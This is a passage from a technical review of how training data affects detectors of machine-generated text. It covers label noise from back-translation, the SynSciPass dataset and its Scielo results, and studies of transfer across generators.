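(1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) × *p* + *e*₁

where *p* is the probability it would have learned from correct labels. Here *e*₀ is zero and *e*₁ is 0.18, so the detector learns 0.82*p* + 0.18. That reaches 0.5 when *p* is 0.39. In effect, the near-copies have lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.39.

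The formula multiplies by 0.82 and adds 0.18, so it never changes which of two texts scores higher. In principle, then, AUROC doesn't change, and a builder can undo the damage by choosing the threshold afterwards on human texts with reliable labels. But a real detector learns from a few thousand examples and only approximates the formula, so some of the harm would remain.

### When the near-copies cluster

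The 18% figure assumes that the near-copies are spread evenly over all kinds of human text, which may not be true. Back-translated abstracts from KP20K, for instance, would resemble human computer-science writing much more than human writing about poverty or climate. The table gives the learned probability for different numbers of human excerpts that resemble the 1,000 near-copies, with and without oversampling.

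| Human excerpts resembling the near-copies | Learned probability, with oversampling | Learned probability, without |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,686 | 18% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 50% |
| 361 | 50% | 73% |
| 169 (a tenth) | 68% | 86% |

If fewer than about 360 of the human excerpts are of the relevant kind, a detector will flag human texts of that kind even at a threshold of 0.5. The second row is the case where the builder back-translates 1,000 of the training set's own human texts and a detector matches each copy to its original. Without oversampling, each pair gives equal weight to both labels, so the detector can do no better than 50% on these pairs. Oversampling reduces the effect in every case because each human excerpt counts almost three times.

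Theoretical work on label noise usually assumes simpler errors than back-translation produces. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the well-known result that the right decision at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't change if labels flip at random at the same rate in both classes, and that rate is below 50%. Errors from back-translation are neither random nor equally common in both classes, because it turns only human labels into machine ones, and does so for particular kinds of text. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers the more general case where the chance of a wrong label can depend on the example itself, which describes near-copies better.

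This may not apply at all to the competition's own data in Glazkova and Glazkov's experiment. If all the back-translated texts started from machine-written ones, as the printed sample did, their machine labels were true whatever the translator changed. People wrote the KP20K abstracts, so labelling their back-translations as machine-written could add noise. But the translator leaves traces, and texts with traces that a detector can recognise add no noise. If a detector could recognise half of the 1,000 back-translations, the remaining 500 would teach it to give human text a probability of about 10% of being machine-written.

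The small loss from back-translation fits this account. Label noise barely affects F1 scores like Glazkova and Glazkov's as long as the near-copies don't cluster. They did not test recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which might have shown a larger effect or none.

### Labels that are plainly wrong

Wrong labels can come from carelessness as well as from a doubtful method. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports a fault in DetectRL, a benchmark that pairs human and machine documents with deliberately altered versions of each. In one of its ready-made evaluation sets, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human contained machine text, and 10,847 of the 32,574 records in the matching training set had wrong labels. The benchmark's builders introduced the errors when they assembled the sets, and the source documents were correct. A simple check exposed the errors by matching the records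 to the source documents and comparing how many three-character sequences they shared. The researchers now run this check on every sample they draw and reject any that fail.

This error is the opposite of the one back-translation causes, and it harms the opposite kind of user, one who sets a high threshold for flagging text. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of texts labelled human and machine, and a third of the "human" ones are really machine-written. For every 1,000 texts correctly labelled machine, there are then 333 similar texts labelled human, so a detector learns to give typical machine text a probability of 1,000 ÷ 1,333, or 75%. It still catches such text at a threshold of 0.5, but a university that flags only text scoring 0.9 or higher, to avoid falsely accusing students, would catch hardly any.

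Random errors do the same to both classes. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) flipped 10% of the training labels at random to test how label noise affects detectors. By the formula above, a detector that learned such labels perfectly would never give a text a probability below 10% or above 90%. The paper's training method still worked, and its performance generally fell less than that of other methods.

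The same work tried two standard remedies for wrong labels, including Co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each selects the examples the other learns from. It reports that neither suits this field well, because the labels in detection data are mostly correct but inexact. This is true of back-translated human text. A machine produced the wording, so the label is correct, but it may only teach a detector to mistake human writing for machine text. Dropping the examples a network fits worst would remove the near-copies, but it would also remove the most human-like text from good generators, which is the most important text for training a detector. It is simpler to compare each back-translation with its original before training and discard those that hardly changed, and this would catch more than CoAT's filter for exact copies.

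## SynSciPass: translated and GPT-2 text in a detector for publishers

Near-copies are a problem for datasets with two labels, because the builder must call a back-translated text either human-written or machine-written. Domenic Rosati, who led the winning team in DAGPap22, used more labels in the dataset *SynSciPass*, which records whether a text generator, a paraphraser or a translator produced each passage. The aim was to protect authors who use such tools legitimately, for example to translate their own papers.

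### Building the dataset

Rosati sampled 100,000 human passages from the full text of papers on arXiv and PubMed. Each has two to ten sentences, and their average length of 142 tokens is roughly that of the DAGPap22 excerpts. Rosati then drew about 1,000 of these passages for each tool and ran the tool on them.

| Label | Tools (passages kept) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | BLOOM, a large open multilingual model (1,073); SCIgen, a program that assembles nonsense computer-science papers (822); GPT-2 medium, a compressed GPT-2 and a GPT-2 fine-tuned on arXiv papers (998 each) | 4,889 |
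| Paraphrased | Spinbot (990); two versions of the PEGASUS model retrained to paraphrase (1,000 each) | 2,990 |
| Translated and back | Google Translate through Chinese (901); an OPUS model through Spanish (794); the same kind of model fine-tuned on scientific articles (901) | 2,596 |
| Human | None | 99,064 |

(The text of the paper gives 99,989 human passages, but the table gives 99,064.)

For GPT-2 and BLOOM, Rosati used the first sentence of a human passage as the prompt, fed the output back in until there was enough text, and then deleted the human sentence, which kept human writing out of the machine class. Both models used greedy decoding, so the repetitive GPT-2 passages were probably easier to detect than sampled text would have been.

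The dataset is about 90% human because Rosati wanted to reflect how rare machine-written papers were, at an estimated few per million. This imbalance inflates some scores. A detector trained on the four labels reached a micro-averaged F1 of 99.6%, but micro-averaging gives every passage equal weight, so a program that labeled every passage human would score about 90%. The F1 scores for the separate labels are more informative, at 97.4% for generated text, 96.9% for paraphrases and 96.2% for translations.

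### The 10% filter

Rosati measured how similar each tool's output was to its source and discarded any output with a similarity above 10%. The paper doesn't name the measure, but it was more likely based on long runs of words than on single words. Even quite similar texts score low when long runs are compared. The European Parliament sentence in the KDDI experiments kept 21 of its 28 words after a round trip through French. If Rosati had compared single words, a limit of 10% would have removed nearly every back-translation, yet at least 794 of roughly 1,000 survived for each translation system.

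*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026), a study of AI-written mathematics, uses the same limit and does name its measure, the overlap in runs of eight words. If each word has a 75% chance of surviving back-translation, independently of its neighbours, a run of eight survives with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%. A passage would therefore reach the limit when about a quarter of its words have changed. Real changes come in clusters and leave more long runs intact, so in practice the translator would have to change somewhat more.

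The filter protects the detector from label noise caused by near-copies. It is better than leaving out back-translation altogether, as Kashnitsky and colleagues did, because it keeps the back-translations that differ from the original text.

The filter also makes the data less realistic, as Rosati acknowledges. Someone who paraphrases a paper to hide plagiarism may well leave much of the wording in place, and the filter removes those passages. They are missing from the test set too, so the 96.2% for translations applies only to heavily altered text. Of about 3,000 back-translations, 404 are missing. If the filter removed all of them and a detector would have missed every one, a detector that catches 96% of the remaining passages would catch only 83% of the full set. A builder could avoid this overstatement by filtering only the training passages.

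### Moving between the two datasets

Rosati trained the encoder DeBERTa on DAGPap22 and on *SynSciPass*, then tested each detector on both datasets and on a third set made from Scielo, a collection of scientific articles in several languages. These are the F1 scores:

| Tested on | Detector trained on DAGPap22 | Detector trained on *SynSciPass* |
|---|---|---|
| DAGPap22 | 99.6 | 81.3 |
| *SynSciPass* | 31.4 | 98.6 |
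| Scielo | 52.0 | 65.6 |

Each detector is nearly perfect on its own data. The DAGPap22 detector does poorly on *SynSciPass*, with an F1 of 31.4 for the machine class, only modestly better than the roughly 17 it would get by flagging every passage. The *SynSciPass* detector does much better on DAGPap22, which the wider range of tools in *SynSciPass* may explain.

How good the 81.3 for Rosati's detector is depends on which F1 was used. About 69% of the DAGPap22 texts are machine-written, so a program that flagged every text would have a machine-class F1 of 81.7, slightly better than the detector. But the competition scored entries on "average F1", which may mean the micro average. With two classes, the micro average equals accuracy, so flagging every text would score 69.

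The organisers' figures support the second reading. Their word-count classifier correctly labelled about 57% of the human excerpts and, on average across the seven machine sources, 93% of the machine excerpts. If the sources were similar in size, that gives an accuracy of 82%, which is also the F1 they reported. Rosati lists 81.3 beside that baseline, so 81.3 is probably on the same scale, which would mean that the *SynSciPass* detector transferred to some extent. However, the two datasets overlap, since both include text from Spinbot, and GPT-Neo, the small model in DAGPap22, resembles GPT-2.

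### Removing one generator at a time

Rosati also trained detectors on *SynSciPass* with one generator's passages removed. The table gives F1 on text from each generator:

| Training data | BLOOM | Compressed GPT-2 | arXiv GPT-2 | GPT-2 medium | SCIgen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of *SynSciPass* | 96.3 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| Without arXiv GPT-2 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
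| Without BLOOM | 28.0 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 91.7 | 100.0 |

Removing the arXiv GPT-2 from the training data had no effect on detecting its text, presumably because two other versions of GPT-2 were still in it. Removing BLOOM made detection of BLOOM text much worse, even though nearly 3,000 GPT-2 passages remained.

These scores come from few passages, about 100 per generator if Rosati tested on the held-out tenth of the data. If each generator's test set held only machine text, the detector had no human passages to flag by mistake, so precision was 100% and recall was F1 ÷ (2 − F1). On that assumption, the detector trained on everything caught about 93% of the BLOOM passages and the one trained without BLOOM caught about 16%, a drop too large to be due to chance.

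The smaller differences are less reliable. The score for GPT-2 medium rose from 90.7 to 94.4 after the arXiv GPT-2 was removed. Rosati took this as a sign that a generator trained on general text may be more useful than one tuned to the subject. On the same assumption, the rise means six more passages caught out of 100, which could easily be luck.

A detector trained on GPT-2 text therefore learned to detect other GPT-2 text and very little else. BLOOM was released in 2022, three years after GPT-2, and the generators that publishers face now are much further from GPT-2 than BLOOM is.

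### What the Scielo scores mean

The Scielo test comes closest to the case Rosati cared about. It has 1,000 passages of human-written English, each paired with a human-written Spanish version that Rosati put through Google Translate to obtain a machine passage in English. The two English versions have much the same meaning but different wording, with a BLEU score of 40.9 between them (identical texts score 100).

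Training on *SynSciPass* in place of DAGPap22 raised F1 from 52.0 to about 66, and Rosati presents this as an improvement, though not one large enough to make the detectors safe. Precision and recall tell a worse story. The best F1, 66.5, belongs to a detector trained only on the translations in *SynSciPass*, with recall of 99.1% and precision of 50.0%:

- Recall of 99.1% means that the detector flagged 991 of the 1,000 machine passages.
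- Precision of 50.0% means that those 991 were half of everything it flagged, so it flagged 1,982 passages.
- The other 991 flagged passages were human, so the detector flagged 99.1% of the human passages as well.

A program that flagged all 2,000 passages would have precision of 50%, recall of 100% and an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 66.7. None of the six detectors beat it. The last column below comes from the same arithmetic:

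| Training data | Recall | Precision | F1 | Human passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGPap22 | 54.6% | 49.6% | 52.0 | about 56% |
| DAGPap22, after extra pretraining on scientific text | 65.7% | 50.4% | 57.0 | about 65% |
| *SynSciPass* | 94.5% | 50.2% | 65.6 | about 94% |
| *SynSciPass*, translations only | 99.1% | 50.0% | 66.5 | about 99% |
| *SynSciPass* without Google and the Scielo-tuned translator | 99.1% | 50.1% | 66.5 | about 99% |
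| *SynSciPass* and DAGPap22 | 93.9% | 50.4% | 65.6 | about 92% |

All six detectors were between 49% and 51% accurate, about the same as chance, and F1 rises over the first four rows only because the detectors flag more passages. On a balanced test, flagging a random share *q* of the passages gives 50% precision and recall of *q*, so F1 is *q* ÷ (*q* + 0.5). That is 52 for *q* = 0.55 and 66 for *q* = 0.95. The detectors trained on *SynSciPass* were much worse for authors than the DAGPap22 one, because they would flag nearly everyone's writing.

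Class imbalance can't be the cause, because *SynSciPass* is 90% human and a detector without evidence either way should lean heavily towards the human label. Something in the human Scielo passages must have looked like strong evidence of a machine. Unfamiliar journals and subjects may have been enough, since all the human training passages came from arXiv and PubMed. Alternatively, authors or professionals may have translated many of the English passages from the Spanish ones, in which case a detector that has learned to spot translated prose would flag both halves of the test. Adding passages that people first wrote in English for the same journals would help separate these explanations.

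The detectors' confidence was a little informative. Rosati reports the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages a detector's error rate as it moves from answering only its surest cases to answering all of them. Lower is better, and random guesses on a balanced test would score about 50. The translation-only detector scored 41.3, so its surest answers were right more often than chance, and a threshold set on Scielo text might have recovered some accuracy. The detector trained on all of *SynSciPass* scored 51.3, no better than guessing.

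### One machine label or several

Rosati argues that a detector should identify the kind of tool used, rather than only flag text as machine-written, because the editor's next step depends on the tool. If software translated a passage, the editor can check whether the translation conveys the meaning and perhaps suggest a professional translator. If software paraphrased it, the editor can look for a copied source. If software generated it, the editor should examine the research itself more closely.

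Recording which tool produced each text also takes almost no extra work, because the person building the dataset ran the tool. Anyone who wants only two classes can merge the labels later, but they can't recover the tool from a single machine label.

Each program in *SynSciPass* did only one job. Google only translated and Spinbot only paraphrased, so a detector could score 96% by recognising the programs without learning anything general about translation or paraphrasing. Rosati left out GPT-3 because it could do all three jobs, and suggested that others study it. The BLOOM result also suggests that the detector recognised programs. GPT-2 and SCIgen still represented the "generated" label, but the detector did not give that label to most BLOOM passages. Today people use the same chatbot to translate, polish and draft, so a label that depends on telling programs apart has little value.

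Recent experiments give one model several jobs. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each polish human texts sentence by sentence, rewrite them more freely, or continue them from a short opening. They assigned the labels according to the instructions, whatever the result looked like. A detector that had to choose among these three labels and "human" would be right 25% of the time by guessing. Theirs had these accuracies:

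| Kind of text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Five-sentence stories | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Introductions to arXiv papers | 72.9% | 93.0% |

Text from the same program therefore differs detectably depending on the task. The difference was smallest in scientific writing, the case that matters to publishers, although Zhao and colleagues had only 204 introductions, which may partly explain why.

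Their detector was also fragile. Its accuracy on the GPT-4o news texts fell from 98.1% to 77.0% when the test included versions reworded by a paraphrasing model. Adding such versions to the training data, under their original labels, brought accuracy back to 94.8%. Adding them also raised accuracy from 62.1% to 86.9% on a test that included rewordings by GPT-5.1, which had produced none of the training text. The machine-made training text helped because it resembled what the detector would face.

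Different detectors may be needed to separate different kinds of text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a logistic regression separated AI-edited from AI-generated text with 93.2% accuracy, but human from AI-edited text with only 69.8%. The better version of EditLens, a neural detector trained to estimate how much AI has edited a text, scored 93.1% between human and edited text and 77.6% between edited and generated text. A single model can still do reasonably well on all three classes, since *MixDetect* (2026) reports a macro-averaged F1 of 0.916.

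### Polished text outside the laboratory

Some conferences let reviewers use a language model to polish their reviews but not to write them. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) polished human reviews from before 2018 and ran them through two commercial detectors that label text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". Pangram labeled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero labeled 3.4% "AI". Translation by a language model led to similar error rates. Saha and colleagues note that at a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 false accusations.

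The third label did not prevent these errors, and a stricter policy is easier to enforce. If a conference banned all use of language models and punished both "AI" and "Mixed", Pangram would have flagged none of the human-written reviews in the test. It would have missed 74.7% of the polished reviews, but these are arguably the least serious violations. This is the best practical argument for using two classes and drawing the boundary at any use of AI.

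Huang and colleagues found the opposite when they compared two and three labels directly. Their two-class detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of Saha and colleagues' polished reviews, even at thresholds that wrongly flag only one human passage in 20,000. Detectors trained with a third class, human passages that a language model had rewritten once for fluency, labelled at most 2.3% of the polished reviews as AI-generated. They labelled about half of the polished reviews in the harder part of the test as human, an error that harms no one if the rules allow polishing.

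The third class, polished text, was of little use on recent arXiv papers. In any month, the detectors labelled at most 1.1% of the text windows as polished, but up to 31.1% as generated. Huang and colleagues suggest that authors now use language models for much more than polishing. Another possible explanation is that the researchers made their polished examples by applying a single prompt once, and a paper revised with a chatbot over several weeks may look different. In their public demonstration, they merged the polished class with the human one.

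Their own paper shows how hard it is to choose a label. They wrote some passages in Chinese, had Claude models translate them into English, and then revised the result. The label "translated" is true of such a passage but leaves out the revision. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) separates the creator of a text from its editor, which gives four classes, but acknowledges that a longer chain of edits would not fit them.

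### What no label can recover

Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, objects to the whole approach. Two researchers could end up with the same argument in the same words, even if one accepted it unread from a model and the other developed it over a long exchange with the model, checking every step. No detector that sees only the final text can tell these two cases apart, however many labels it has.

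This objection is correct, and it also applies to translation. An honest author and a plagiarist can both use Google Translate and leave the same traces. Rosati acknowledged in a footnote that people can use these tools to disguise plagiarism. A tool label can help an editor decide what to ask, but the editor needs other evidence to answer the question, such as drafts or the original Spanish manuscript. Las Vergnas recommends records of this kind. The objection is weaker when editors use the labels modestly, since an editor deciding only whether to check a translation doesn't need to know how the author did the thinking.

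Some systems avoid the question by excluding translation. According to Las Vergnas, the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside its scope. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for journalists whose builders also want to separate machine translation and grammar correction from harmful generated text. But a classifier receives only the text, so it will still score a translation. Ozaman's fine-tuned Kazakh detector flagged 7.7% of AI-polished human passages and 82.5% of passages in which a model had continued about 50 human words. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes the risk of false accusation for authors who polish their own Arabic.

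### A scale or a map

The score of a detector trained on only two classes, human and machine text, can also reflect how much AI editing a text has had. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read a language model's internal states and were trained only on human and machine examples. The scores of one version rose strongly with the amount of AI editing. Huang and colleagues found the same for their two-class detector, whose score had a rank correlation of 0.649 with the degree of editing. The best version of EditLens, which was trained on the degree of editing itself, reached 0.651. A journal could therefore use an ordinary two-class detector and set the threshold according to how much editing it tolerates.

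A single scale doesn't show what kind of editing a text has had, though. A lightly polished paragraph and a careful machine translation could both score 0.4, and an editor might want to ignore one and check the other. Rosati's labels still provide some of this information.

The other alternative is to mark which parts of a text a machine wrote. Tolstykh and colleagues included about 27,700 mixed texts in their corpus and marked the machine-written stretches to the character. They made these texts by having models fill gaps in human texts or continue them, and by having people edit machine text. Such marks suit a paper in which a chatbot wrote the introduction. They don't help with a translated paper, because software chose all the words and the marks would cover the whole text, even though the ideas came from a person. A dataset that covers translated papers needs a label for translation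 and human passages from the same journals. The Scielo test shows that *SynSciPass* lacked those human passages.

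## Thirteen generators compared as sources of training text

When Rosati removed BLOOM passages from the *SynSciPass* training data, the detector missed most BLOOM text, even though thousands of GPT-2 passages remained. In 2023, Pu and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether detectors work across generators. They trained a separate detector on the output of each of thirteen generators and tested every detector on all thirteen.

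The generators were GPT-1, four sizes of GPT-2, three sizes of GPT-Neo, GPT-J, two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, GPT-3 and GPT-4. The GPT-3 version was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Collecting the GPT-4 text cost about $450, so a cheaper substitute would have been useful.

Pu and colleagues took 5,000 human texts of each of three kinds (news, film reviews and Wikipedia articles). Each generator continued the first 20 tokens of every text, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.96. The researchers used 80% of the pairs for training and 10% for testing, so each test set held 500 human and 500 machine texts. The detector was ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot words that a smaller network had swapped into ordinary sentences. It was 94% to 96% accurate on average when tested on text from the same generator it had been trained to detect.

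To measure how well one generator's text substitutes for another's, they defined an accuracy gap. Write A(M, N) for the accuracy, on generator N's test set, of a detector trained on generator M's text. Then

gap from M to N = A(N, N) − A(M, N)

If a detector trained on GPT-4 text is 92% accurate on GPT-4's test set and one trained on GPT-3 text is 88% accurate, the gap is 4 points. A gap near zero means that the other generator's text was as good for training as the tested generator's own, and a negative gap means it was better.

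### Smaller and larger versions of a model

Detectors trained on a mid-sized model usually worked on the next size up. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Pair | News, smaller to larger | News, larger to smaller | Reviews, smaller to larger | Reviews, larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 3.64 | 5.46 | 1.47 | 5.48 |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B | −1.11 | 1.18 | −1.50 | 1.47 |
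| GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | 0.04 | 2.16 | −2.31 | 3.41 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | −4.40 | 4.94 | −0.02 | 0.32 |

In all eight comparisons, the gap is smaller when the detector is trained on the smaller model and tested on the larger one than the other way round. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 is not strictly a small GPT-4. They conjecture that a mid-sized model leaves similar artefacts to its larger version, but a wider range of them. Suppose the larger model's texts show artefacts A or B, and the smaller model's show A, B or C. A detector trained on the smaller model would learn all three and recognise the larger model's texts, but one trained on the larger model would miss texts whose only artefact is C. Pu and colleagues left the search for the artefacts to later work.

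Chance may explain some of the table. On news, the detector trained on GPT-2 large beat the one trained on GPT-2 XL by 4.4 points on XL's text and by 4.9 points on large's text. The XL detector was worse even on text from the model it was trained on, and one unlucky training run would produce the same figures. Pu and colleagues don't report repeated runs. With 1,000 test texts, chance in the choice of texts also shifts a difference by about a point, which is as large as several of the gaps. The agreement across eight comparisons is better evidence than any single row, but Pu and colleagues found the asymmetry only on news and reviews and do not claim it for Wikipedia.

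OpenAI's 2019 experiments seemed to show the opposite, that training on a larger GPT-2 transfers better. But OpenAI compared one detector's accuracy on two generators, and the larger model's text is harder for any detector. Most of the conflict disappears when each detector is compared with one trained on the test generator's own text. OpenAI's detector trained on the 774-million-parameter model scored 95.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model's nucleus samples, 0.3 points below the detector trained on those samples. When the detector trained on the larger model was tested on the smaller model's text, the gap was at least 1.0 point. The ruGPT3 results in CoAT may conflict with Pu and colleagues' for the same reason.

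### Mixing the sources

No detector worked on all thirteen generators. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were the most isolated: every detector except the one trained on GPT-4 had a large accuracy gap on GPT-3. Pu and colleagues therefore tried two ways of combining the sources. They let the thirteen detectors vote, and they trained a single detector on a mixture of all the text. They then removed some generators from the mixture. These are the accuracies on news:

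| Training text | Average over 13 generators | GPT-4 | GPT-3 | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, majority vote | 81.1% | 50.6% | 52.9% | 58.8% |
| Mixture of all 13 | 88.0% | 88.2% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Without GPT-4, LLaMA 13B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-2 XL | 88.2% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| Without GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 79.5% | 42.7% | 52.3% | 83.5% |
| Without LLaMA 7B and 13B | 91.6% | 93.2% | 91.4% | 80.8% |

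The vote failed on GPT-4 text because only a few of the thirteen detectors recognised it. The mixture worked far better. Removing the largest model from each of four families barely reduced its performance, so a builder could have left those models out and saved the $450.

Removing both OpenAI models from the training data left accuracy on GPT-4 at 42.7%. Since half of the test texts are human, the detector must have flagged human text more often than GPT-4 text, by 14.6 percentage points. Its training data still included GPT-1, all four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J and both LLaMA models. On film reviews, the same removal lowered accuracy on GPT-4 from 94.4% to 62.8%.

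The difference between the two groups probably comes from training rather than size. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been trained to follow instructions, while the other eleven generators had only been trained to continue text. Unlike GPT-2, GPT-3 was closely related to GPT-4, which made it a useful substitute.

Adding text from more generators can also reduce accuracy. The news detector was five points more accurate on GPT-4 when trained without the two LLaMA models. LLaMA's news text was the hardest to detect in the full mixture, so it may have made the two classes harder to separate, as near-copies of human text do. On reviews, removing the LLaMA models left accuracy on GPT-4 unchanged, so the gain on news may be due to chance in one training run.

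### A detector that learned about GPT-4 from GPT-2

Zhan, He and colleagues (2023), in *G3Detector*, reported a much better result for GPT-2 text in the same year. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 10,000 human-written and 10,000 machine-written sentences from a German–English translation benchmark. The machine-written sentences came from GPT-2, GPT-3.5, BART or T5. BART and T5 are sequence-to-sequence models, which take one text as input and produce another. The table gives the share of each kind of test text that the detectors labelled correctly.

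| Test text | Trained on GPT-2 | Trained on BART | Trained on T5 | Trained on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.7% | 94.3% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| T5 | 94.7% | 99.7% | 95.8% | 68.7% |
| Google Translate | 88.0% | 88.3% | 89.4% | 86.0% |
| Human | 89.1% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 96.5% |

(The paper's averages for the T5 column are unreliable. Its table gives 96.90% over seven generators and its text 96.61%, but the seven cells average 96.45%.)

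The detector trained on GPT-2 text caught 92.0% of GPT-4's sentences, and the one trained on T5 text caught 94.8%. That is a difference of 14 sentences out of 500, which could be chance. The difference on human text matters much more, because the GPT-2 detector wrongly flagged 10.9% of human sentences and the T5 detector 1.6%. At these rates, if a publisher received 1,000 texts, 100 of them from GPT-4, the GPT-2 detector would catch 92 of those and wrongly flag about 98 human texts. The T5 detector would catch 95 and wrongly flag about 14.

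Training a detector only on recent generators can leave it weak on older ones. The detector trained on GPT-3.5 text was the best on GPT-4 but missed almost a third of T5's sentences and 30% of BART's.

Zhan and colleagues adopted the detector trained on T5, which had the most difficulty with text from Google Translate. They attribute this to back-translation, which they used to produce that text. The detector caught 89.4% of Google Translate's sentences on translation and 78.7%, 72.8% and 69.5% on three sets of dialogue, while it caught all of GPT-4's dialogue. The KDDI experiments would lead one to expect this difficulty, since back-translation leaves most of a short human reply unchanged.

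### Does the translation task explain the conflict?

The two 2023 papers report very different results. Averaging the GPT-4 and human rows for the GPT-2 column gives a balanced accuracy of 90.6%, whereas Pu and colleagues' mixture of eleven other generators scored 42.7%. The difference in text length makes the gap more puzzling, because single sentences should be harder to classify than 120-token passages.

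The translation task is a plausible cause. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, every system translated the same kind of German sentence, so GPT-2 had little room to drift off topic. A detector could also learn the literal phrasing and common words of machine translation from GPT-2's output and recognize them in GPT-4's. Zhan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, BART and T5 on the benchmark data rather than only prompting them. Their GPT-2 text is competent translation, while Pu and colleagues' is free continuation that often loses coherence.

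A test with paraphrased text supports this. Zhan and colleagues ran human sentences through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model built on T5, and the detector labelled only 3.6% of them human. The detector seems to have learned to recognize machine rewording, even when a person wrote the original.

Translation can't be the whole explanation, because the T5 detector also caught at least 99.3% of the legal and medical cases that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made up, which are not translations. It was right on only 83.9% of human medical text, though, so some of its success outside translation came with a tendency to flag unfamiliar writing. Formatting may also have helped. Text in benchmark collections often has odd spacing or punctuation that a chatbot would not produce, and Zhan and colleagues describe no step to make the formatting of human and machine text match. A formatting difference would explain why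 the detector trained on GPT-3.5 text detected GPT-4 text so easily but did so poorly on T5 text.

Testing Zhan and colleagues' GPT-2 detector on Pu and colleagues' news passages would show how much the results depend on the task. Until someone does that, the safer reading for people building detectors is that training on GPT-2 text helped when GPT-2 performed the same task as the generator of the test text.

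### Leaving out a whole family

By 2026 researchers had enough generators to hold out a whole family at a time, as Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did with seven families from MAGE in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*. (This is a different group from the 2023 paper's, though the first authors have the same name.) El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, added three newer models to the same benchmark. Their detector is a linear classifier that receives 284 measurements of features such as sentence structure, emotional vocabulary and named entities in each text.

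| Family left out of training | Plain BERT, accuracy | Linguistic classifier, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 0.670 |
| OpenAI's GPT models | 78.6% | 0.610 |
| OPT | 82.1% | 0.715 |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 0.692 |
| GLM | 92.4% | 0.562 |
| BigScience (BLOOM) | 96.4% | 0.594 |
| EleutherAI (GPT-J, GPT-NeoX) | 96.7% | 0.527 |

The columns use different measures, so only the order of the rows can be compared, and that order is nearly reversed from one column to the other. The three families that were easiest for BERT were the hardest for the linguistic classifier. Part of the reversal may come from the mix of classes, because macro F1 depends on that mix and Pu, Cheng and colleagues balanced the classes within each family. Even so, it would be unwise to call a generator "easy to transfer to" without naming the detector.

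In the BERT column, BLOOM text was easy to detect when the training data included six other families, whereas training on GPT-2 and SCIgen was not enough in *SynSciPass*. FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, was the hardest family to detect, which fits the trouble Zhan and colleagues' GPT-3.5 detector had with T5.

Pu, Cheng and colleagues then fixed the training set at 12,000 texts and varied the number of families in it. BERT's accuracy on unseen OPT text rose from 72.8% with two families to 78.1% with five, and its accuracy on FLAN-T5 text rose from 51.2% to 58.1%. They conclude that variety matters rather than volume. The experiment shows that variety helps, but it can't rule out an effect of volume because they held volume constant.

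El Attar and colleagues also ran a harder test on four unfamiliar kinds of text, with machine versions by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI. The linguistic classifier's macro F1 was 0.811, only slightly below the 0.832 it reached on familiar material. Longformer, a neural encoder, fell from 0.907 to 0.703. Most of the training text came from older models such as OPT, FLAN-T5 and GPT-J, so the linguistic classifier learned something from older models' text that applies to newer models. But its score combines results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the GPT-4 text may account for much of it.

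Lexical richness, or how varied the vocabulary is, carried over best to unseen generator families. One measure of it is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Lexical richness measures were the only group whose removal consistently hurt detection of unseen families. Other signals proposed in earlier papers helped with some families and not others. Top-k sampling and machine translation also produce text with a narrow vocabulary, so training on prompted GPT-2 output or back-translated text may at least teach a detector to use a signal that carries over.

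### Prompts, models and subjects

How a builder prompts a model and what the model writes about can matter as much as which model it is. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, separated these effects. They used seven models of 14 to 123 billion parameters, six ways of prompting and four kinds of text, and trained a detector for every combination. Then they changed one element at a time:

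- **Prompt.** The hardest case was a prompt containing three human texts as examples. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when detectors moved to or from text made this way. The other prompts made little difference.
- **Model.** Detectors trained on Qwen or Solar text did poorly on Llama text, but most other changes of model did little harm.
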